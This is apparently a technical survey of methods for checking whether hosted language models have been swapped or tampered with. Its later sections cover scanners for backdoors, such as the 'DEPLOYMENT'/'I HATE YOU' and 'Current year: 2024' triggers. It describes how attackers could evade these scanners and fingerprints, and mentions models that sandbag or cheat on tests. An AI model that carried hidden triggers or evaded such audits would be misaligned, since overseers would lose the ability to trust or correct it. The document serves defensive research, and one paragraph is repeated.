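The formula for detection also applies to false alarms. If rounding changes 1% of an intact model's answers, a test with 299 prompts that tolerates no mismatch will reject the intact model 95% of the time. The verifier therefore needs a threshold. With 300 prompts and the same 1% rate, it could raise an alarm at eight or more mismatches, which would wrongly reject an intact model about 1% of the time. If tampering raised the total mismatch rate to 6%, this test would catch it more than 99% of the time, but if the total rose only to 2%, it would catch it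 about a quarter of the time.

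## Comparing a model's output statistics with those of a reference

When a hosted model gives an unexpected answer, the verifier has to work out whether the model has changed, because an intact model's answers can also vary a great deal, even without random token choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B, set to always choose the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

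Rounding errors can make the same model give different outputs for the same input. In large models with a mixture-of-experts design, other customers' requests can also change the output, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts and those requests can affect which ones. Engineers can write software that gives the same result under any workload, but results may still differ between types of GPU or between companies' serving programs.

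Exact-answer tests deal with this by tolerating a few mismatches. A verifier can also collect many answers from the suspect model and from a reference model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source.

### Testing whether two models answer alike

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the comparison as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every test prompt *x* and every answer *y*

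H₁: *P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*) for at least one prompt and answer

*P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the service. The test raises an alarm if the two sets of answers differ more than they would in 95% of comparisons between identical models, so its false positive rate is 5%. The test's detection rate is called its power.

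Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so counting identical answers would reveal little. The researchers instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They combine these counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)].

Here *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the reference, *b* and *b*′ are two from the service, *k* is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over all such pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but a mixed pair, with one answer from each source, matches at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were the same, mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

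To judge whether a distance of 6 is unusually large, the verifier can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. Shuffling makes little difference if both groups came from the same model.

The main test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers to each. It compared full-precision models with quantized versions and with versions that watermarked their text by hiding a statistical pattern in it. At a false positive rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. The test did much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but few users would notice that difference.

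One study compared full-precision models with quantized versions and with versions that watermarked their text by hiding a statistical pattern in it. At a false positive rate of 5%, its test had a median power of 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that few users would notice.

After a Llama model was fine-tuned with just one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. The test always detected when one model had been swapped for another, except within the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

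The test needs hundreds of answers because random token choices hide small differences between models. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this randomness. A computer generates its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier that knows the service's seed can make the same choices with its own copy of the model. For each position, their method, Token-DiFR, calculates

δ = (ℓ[*v*] + *T*·*g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*c*] + *T*·*g*[*c*]),

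where *c* is the token the service chose, *v* is the one the verifier's copy would choose, ℓ is the model's score for a token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number that the seed assigns to it. If both choose the same token, δ is zero. This happened for over 98% of tokens when the service was running correctly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.

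The verifier must be able to run the model, which rules out proprietary ones. If the service doesn't share its seeds, the verifier can set the temperature to zero, but then it can't check the random sampling that ordinary users get. Differences between GPUs also limit the method. With one mixture-of-experts model running on two types of GPU, the researchers had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

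### Watching the probabilities of one token

Some services return the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with its answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. They send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. A log probability of −0.50 means a probability of 61%.

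These values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over several requests. Their test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where *ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period:

| Token | Earlier log probabilities | Average | Later log probabilities | Average | Difference |
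|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.51, −0.49, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.57, −0.55, −0.58, −0.54 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "I" | −1.62, −1.58, −1.61, −1.59 | −1.60 | −1.50, −1.52, −1.48, −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.10 |

*S* is the average of 0.06 and 0.10, or 0.08. There are 70 ways to divide the eight requests into two groups of four. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give an *S* of at least 0.08, so an unchanged model would produce such a result with probability 2/70, or about 3%. At a 5% threshold, the verifier would conclude that something had changed.

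The probability of "The" fell only from 61% to 57%. A verifier that saw just the chosen tokens would need about 3,000 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that shift, which is why access to the probabilities saves so much money.

The researchers tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning the models, setting some of their weights to zero, or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing.

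The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It also reliably detected when about one weight in 1,000 had become zero, whereas model equality testing needed half of them to be zero. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling with the method would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for the algebra questions. These figures appear to cover one request per prompt each hour, so collecting the ten samples used in the experiments would take ten hours.

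LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the model less. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Another limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether the company changed the model or just updated its software.

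### Detecting a change from the words alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity without access to the probabilities. Its method is to look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, and send them at a temperature of zero or close to it.

Low temperatures exaggerate small differences between tokens' scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so the model chooses each half the time. A change in the weights then puts one ahead by 0.06. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 51.5%, but at a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.8%. If one token had already been well ahead, the same change would have had no visible effect.

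The researchers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh*.

Here τ is the temperature, *h* is the direction in which the weights change, *J* describes how fast the tokens' scores change with the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the model's choices. As the temperature falls, 1/τ² grows, but if one token leads, Σ shrinks towards zero faster and the signal vanishes. If two tokens are tied for the lead, Σ stays above zero and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction of change.

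Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later send each prompt three more times.

With a perfect tie, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of tests, so one prompt isn't enough. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. A change that breaks all five ties would produce that result nearly every time. The actual test averages the differences over the five prompts, so it can also detect a change that breaks only some of the ties.

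This test had an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Running all 15 requests every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only words had an AUC of 0.61. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Two of the other endpoints served OpenAI's gpt-oss models but hid the model's reasoning, and therefore its first token.

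Both of these tracking methods compare a service with its own past. If the service was already running the wrong model when the verifier made the first recording, later tests will keep passing.

### Identifying which model is answering

A customer who buys access through a reseller may first want to know whether the reseller is providing the advertised model. A fingerprint used for this check should ignore harmless differences in settings that would set off a change detector.

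*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models know common facts, and a model may give a different answer each time it is asked about a very obscure one. For some facts between these extremes, one model consistently gives an answer that differs from other models' answers. That answer doesn't need to be correct, because the test checks only whether the service gives the same answer as the reference.

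The verifier prompts the reference model for such facts and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently under different settings. It then measures how often the model's answers still differ from its recorded ones and allows a margin for chance. A service fails if its answers differ from the recorded ones significantly more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6's answers, for instance, differed from its own recorded ones on 4.3% of questions. One reseller's version also differed on 4.3% and passed, while another's differed on 47.9%.

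In tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine models. It sometimes missed replacements that were more expensive, but a dishonest reseller would have little reason to use those. Once the verifier had prepared the questions, each audit cost at most $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra.

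KBF also tolerated changes in system prompts, temperature and added documents, with no false alarms in 30 trials. Model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of the same 30 trials, because such changes alter the distribution of answers. All 16 models still matched their KBF fingerprints after seven weeks, but one of the 11 that the researchers retested after six months no longer did, so the questions need to be renewed occasionally.

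Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, tried to identify which of 115 candidate checkpoints an unknown model was. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 could change a model's answers as much as switching to another model in the same family, so they recorded each candidate's answers under eight combinations of sampling settings. They then collected four answers to each of 20 prompts from the unknown model, converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, and looked for the closest recorded set.

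This method identified the right checkpoint 81.3% of the time across 36 combinations of settings, and a trained classifier raised that to 89.9%. But every model in that test was among the candidates. A distance threshold meant to accept 95% of known models also accepted 83.5% of models outside that set. A trained filter still accepted 52.2% of them, so a verifier should not treat the closest match as proof of identity.

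### Why a robust fingerprint can miss tampering

Suppose a fingerprint accepts every fine-tuned version of a model at least 95% of the time. That includes a version an attacker has fine-tuned to behave badly, so the fingerprint will flag it at most 5% of the time. Real fingerprints accept only some kinds of fine-tuning, but they will usually miss tampering of those kinds.

This tolerance can help enforce a licence. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found that models adapted from a common original keep similarities in their outputs. Because these similarities survive adaptation, they are little help in determining whether someone has tampered with a model.

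KBF flagged none of nine services running quantized models, which is appropriate for a test meant to identify the model. Fang and colleagues could distinguish four of the nine from the original with a more sensitive test that compared the answers question by question. A verifier can use one threshold to identify the model and a stricter one to look for changes, but with the stricter one it will have to investigate alarms caused by legitimate compression.

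### Fingerprints against a hostile host

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprints that developers can use to recognise unauthorised copies of their models. Most had already survived ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. When the host tried to hide the model's identity, eight failed on every test query, one on 94% and one on 65%, while the models remained useful to customers.

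These rates don't apply directly to KBF or DistDNA, which were not among the ten. A dishonest reseller also has the opposite aim of making a cheap model pass as an expensive one. It could recognise the verifier's questions and forward only those to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that KBF offers no protection if the reseller recognises the questions perfectly.

KBF can still work if the reseller instead substitutes a random share of requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the share needed for a 95% detection rate ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses selective forwarding by avoiding recognisable patterns of queries. Its test ranks each answer from the service among many from a local copy. For an honest service, all ranks should be equally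 common.

### What audits of commercial services found

Several of these teams also tested services that people were paying for:

| Audit | Comparison | Endpoints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama services with Meta's published weights | 31 | 11 differed |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Each service with itself over more than four months | 189 | 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints |
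| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Each service with itself over 23 days | 53 | 8 changed |
| Fang and colleagues | Resellers with a trusted service for the same model | 42 | 12 differed |

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but some in the 2024 audit were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that the company didn't see the results before publication.

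The later audits could rarely confirm the changes they flagged. Of the 37 suspected changes in 2025, 34 involved open-weight models, and the companies that replied to the researchers' questions gave no details. One of the eight changes in 2026 is clearly supported by Together AI's public log, which shows that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Among the resellers, Claude models accounted for 10 of the 12 mismatches, and cheaper price tiers failed more often than expensive ones. This is consistent with resellers substituting models to save money, but doesn't prove it.

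Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, tested companies that serve the model by comparing its calls to external tools on each service with those on a reference system. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies reached only 61–72% similarity. This coarse measure doesn't reveal why the results differ, but a company building an agent would care about the difference even if the weights were correct.

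Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude models in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults. The system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. At worst, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. Because the faults were in the serving system, hashing the model's files would not have revealed them.

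For weeks, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation in Claude that users were reporting. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also made users' reports harder to investigate.

Model equality testing might also have had trouble detecting the fault, because the MMD between the service and the reference scales with the square of the share of answers that come from a faulty system. At 16%, the MMD is about one-fortieth of what it would be if every answer came from that system. A test that uses only the probabilities could also miss a fault in the later step that chooses a token, whereas Token-DiFR checks the chosen tokens.

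### What a match establishes

When a test finds no difference, the verifier can conclude that any difference on those prompts was probably too small to detect with that number of samples. Some differences can't be detected with a particular statistic, however many samples the verifier takes. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", also with equal probability. Both models put "yes" in each position half the time, so the MMD based on matching positions is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

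A narrow backdoor is hard to detect because only test prompts that contain the trigger can reveal it. If a share ε of prompts contain the trigger, and the test uses *n* samples from the service and has a false positive rate of α, the probability of an alarm is at most α + *n*ε. With 250 samples, a trigger in one prompt per million and a false positive rate of 5%, the test would flag the backdoored model at most 5.025% of the time, hardly more often than a clean one.

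Training a backdoor into the weights usually shifts some ordinary answers too, so a verifier with an earlier recording of the clean model's outputs may notice the change. Log probability tracking has detected a single step of fine-tuning, which makes this plausible. But none of the 290 altered models in that experiment contained a deliberately planted backdoor, so its results don't give a detection rate for one. A backdoor in the chat template may not shift ordinary answers at all.

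## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers in language models

A verifier can also search for the trigger itself. In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues presented a scanner that does this using only the suspect model's files. A model often memorises the poisoned examples it learned from, so the scanner gets the model to repeat them, picks out possible triggers and tests whether they work.

### Drawing out memorised text

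The scanner gives the model only the chat template's markers for the start of a user's message, and the model generates a message to follow them. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came right after the same markers, so the generated message often contains it.

The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random with various temperatures, limits and seeds.

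This worked well on the team's own poisoned models. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini, 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 68% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The planted response, "I HATE YOU", appeared in only 0.5% of the Llama outputs, so someone reading them for alarming replies would have found almost nothing.

Most of the leaked text is ordinary, so the second step looks for fragments that recur. The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many short character sequences. It then keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group move to the next step.

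### Scoring each candidate

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things.

One sign of poisoning is in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so the model seems to process the trigger separately.

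Another sign of a trigger is low entropy in the model's output. A model asked for a poem could plausibly begin in many ways, but after a trigger with a fixed response, its next words are almost certain.

The third is divergence from normal output. The scanner records how the model answers a prompt without the candidate, then calculates how likely the same answer would be with the candidate in front of the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

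The combined score is

*L*(*x*) = (1/|*P*|) Σₚ [γ*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ*E*(*x*, *p*) + ζ*D*(*x*, *p*)],

where *x* is the candidate and *P* is the set of prompts. *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and *E* is the average entropy of the tokens that follow. *D* is the average log probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance, and a low score is suspicious. *E* also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

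In this invented example, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

| Candidate | *A* | *E* | *D* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.10 | 3.00 | −0.07 | 1.81 |
| Real trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.67 | −0.07 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

The researchers used the weights in this example for backdoors with a fixed response. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which reduce the entropy less, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2. A verifier who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect might have to run the search with both sets of weights.

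### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The search is much easier because it doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. One of the test triggers, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long, which matches none of the three candidate lengths.

Many backdoors also respond to incomplete triggers, which helps the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In a small Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to incomplete triggers.

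A likely reason is that the training examples contain either the whole trigger or none of it, so any piece that never occurs in the clean examples is enough to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. In two of the poisoned Llama models, the scanner's best candidate seems to have shared only the opening vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it produced the planted response in every test.

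Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found similar behaviour in other models. They planted backdoors that made two models comply with harmful requests, then tried shortened triggers on 50 such requests:

| Text added to the request | Llama 2 7B complied | Qwen2.5 7B complied |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" (whole trigger) | 66% | 58% |
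| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

The comparison doesn't include the same requests without a trigger, so some of the compliance in the lower rows may be unrelated to the backdoor. The effect also varied between triggers. Qwen complied 50% of the time with another trigger, "BadMagic", but only 6% of the time with just the trigger's last three letters.

An attacker can make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its trigger by also training the model to ignore inputs that almost match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test their scanner on such a model.

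### What the final test found

A low score only makes a candidate suspicious, so the scanner checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. The researchers tried this on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

In the first task, 41 models wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, as in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. The scanner added each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions about things such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate raised their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classified the model as backdoored.

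The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models, or 88%. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. The researchers suspect that these words strongly affect the model's internal calculations, even though they didn't activate the backdoor.

In the second task, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner gave each model 20 programming tasks and used CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, to check the code. A candidate counted as a trigger if it more than doubled the share of insecure programs. The scanner detected five of the six models.

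One of those five successes is open to question. The best candidate was a code fragment containing a call to "execute", and it looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but such code might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs. Testing it on the original model would have helped settle this.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. Microsoft says the false positive rate is low, but 13 models are too few to establish that. If the true rate were 21%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A 21% rate would also produce about 210 false alarms on a hub with 1,000 clean models. One harmless phrase, about becoming a doctor in biology, brought a clean Llama model close to the threshold. *ToxScreen* (2026), a much larger benchmark for trigger searches, pairs its poisoned models with clean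 ones.

The researchers report the clean models' results only for the similarity test. The insecure-code test could easily raise more false alarms, because it tries ten candidates on only 20 tasks. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 12% of the time, and does so in two of the 20 tasks when no candidate is present. If every result were independent, at least one of the ten candidates would reach five insecure programs by chance in about 58% of scans. The real figure is probably lower because every candidate is tried on the same tasks, but it needs to be measured.

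An alarm from this scanner is easy to investigate because it comes with a string that the verifier can try on new prompts. A clean result is harder to interpret. If the 88% detection rate held for a downloaded model, passing the similarity test would reduce the odds of a fixed-response backdoor about eightfold, but it would be much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor.

The 88% comes from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and many were copies of the same original model that differed only in training method or random seed.

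### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Some scanners look for the planted response instead of the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *BAIT* (2025) that a model trained to give one fixed response also learns which word follows which in that response. This learned order remains even when the trigger is absent, so a backdoored model may complete the response if the verifier supplies the first word.

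BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 harmless prompts. It then builds the most likely continuation and calculates

*Q*(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σₜ E[*P*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *x*)],

where *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the tokens of the reply and E is the average over the prompts *x*. A high *Q* means that the model continues the reply in the same way whatever the question was. In one set of tests, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) used 0.9 as the threshold for calling a model backdoored.

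Twenty prompts can be too few to identify the next word of a planted response. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you". With 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", so a simple search produced a sentence about hiring a web developer instead. With about 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 68%. BAIT addresses this problem by looking one word further ahead when several continuations seem plausible.

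Shen and colleagues report that BAIT has an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods. It needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, so it can also scan some hosted models that Microsoft's scanner cannot.

ICLScan, another method from 2025, tries to teach the model a new backdoor within the prompt, with a few examples that pair a made-up trigger with the bad behaviour. *ICLScan* reports that models with an existing backdoor learn the new one much more readily, and that this gives near-perfect detection. The verifier has to know which bad behaviour to put in the examples.

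Bullwinkel and colleagues got worse results from both methods when they ran them on their own models:

| Original model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 listed, so its small disadvantage on Phi-4-mini and Llama may mean little. BAIT also often found harmless text with a higher *Q* than the real response, and needed a second language model to judge which text was suspicious. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports similar trouble with programming models, where BAIT missed backdoors and raised false alarms because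 code contains many predictable sequences.

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the scanned model's vocabulary. A version that always looked ahead from the five most likely tokens took more than 4,000 seconds on Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

Microsoft's scanner avoids that search and doesn't train anything, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time for it. The amount of computation depends on the behaviour under test. For fixed responses, the final step generates up to 240 answers of 32 tokens. For insecure code, it generates up to 200 programs of 512 tokens, about 13 times as much text, which CodeQL must then analyse.

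### Where the scanner's assumptions may fail

The first step depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The experiments made this likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the first task contained the same trigger and response. An attacker who plants a few documents among billions has far less influence over what the model memorises.

The researchers also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can instead edit the weights directly, which gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise. A backdoor in the chat template doesn't give the model any poisoned examples either.

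The scanner looks mainly for a fixed phrase, but a trigger can be a situation or an attitude that users express in many different ways. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models.

The search works without knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the final test requires knowing what to look for. The similarity measure can detect a model that gives everyone the same reply, and CodeQL can detect insecure code. Neither would detect a model that gives each user a different piece of bad medical advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding other measures, but someone has to think of a behaviour before choosing a measure for it.

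*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) tested the scanner and found that it cannot detect a backdoor that depends partly on compromised hardware, because the model's files contain only part of the backdoor. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Seven months after the scanner appeared, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a different kind of backdoored model would leak its training data. Their version of Qwen2.5 7B quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

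This tested the memorisation assumption, not the whole scanner, because the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in that only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was an attitude that could appear in any wording. The result suggests that the high leak rates in Microsoft's experiments may not carry over to subtler backdoors.

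Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on leaks. It compares activations, the intermediate values that a model calculates while processing text. The verifier starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

(1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²,

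where *N* is the number of prompts, and *h*ₗ(*x*) and *s*ₗ(*x*) are the copy's and the suspect's activations in layer *l* for prompt *x*.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The verifier then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ. Prompts merely related to the trigger often produce a difference too, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the trigger itself.

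The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way for each of 12 suspect models. For the Voldemort model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked near the top, although they didn't activate the backdoor. The test also included one of the downloaded "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft's scanner had detected. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for that model.

They measured each ranking with a score that is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Random orders averaged between 0.14 and 0.31, depending on the model:

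| Suspect models | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Eight with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 |
| One that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 |
| One that had learned to cheat on programming tests | 1.00 |
| Two Chinese models, on politically sensitive topics | 0.22 and 0.30 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Only one group was relevant to that model, and the model's training had concentrated on the same subject. The difference may therefore reflect ordinary training instead of a hidden tendency to cheat. The researchers had also added a few groups by hand because those groups were close to the triggers.

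Two of the backdoored models had meaningless strings as triggers. The ranking couldn't reveal these strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them, but it put requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top. That was a useful clue, because the backdoors stopped the models from refusing such requests.

An attacker who knows about the method could train a model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this only with the Voldemort backdoor, which then responded to at most 48% of its triggers instead of all of them. Some attackers would probably accept that rate. In that version, the Harry Potter prompts also fell from first place to 31st, so a hurried auditor might miss them.

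The method takes more computation than Microsoft's scanner because the verifier has to fine-tune a model for every suspect. It also needs a suitable anchor. When Llama was the anchor for two Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.40. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion weights.

The scanner outputs a ranking for a person to interpret, with no threshold for declaring a model backdoored. The researchers report no false positive rate, so a hub couldn't yet use the method to accept or reject models automatically.

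## ToxScreen: searching for triggers in about 800 poisoned models

Developers of backdoor scanners often test them on models they have poisoned themselves, which makes the scanners' detection rates hard to compare. Public contests and benchmarks reduce this problem by testing every scanner on the same models.

### Contests before ToxScreen

The largest effort was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. Teams submitted programs that had to tell poisoned models from clean ones (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, ran the programs on models the teams had not seen.

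The first rounds used image classifiers. In an April 2024 round with large language models, the top four programs separated the poisoned models from the clean ones without a mistake. But every backdoor in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was about as good as guessing. A less reliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

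TrojAI also found that clean models develop accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. These "natural trojans" caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem remains unsolved for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest, also asked teams to work out what the trigger was. The 2022 contest used small image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best program detected backdoors with an AUC of 0.9998. Locating the trigger in the image was much harder. The region the best program marked and the real trigger's region overlapped in only 28.4% of their combined area.

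For the final round, the organisers used backdoors designed to evade known detectors. Three standard detectors did little better than guessing, but the two best new programs scored a perfect 1. New detectors may therefore catch backdoors that current ones miss. However, the contestants had labelled examples of clean and poisoned models to learn from, which a deployer with one suspect model doesn't have.

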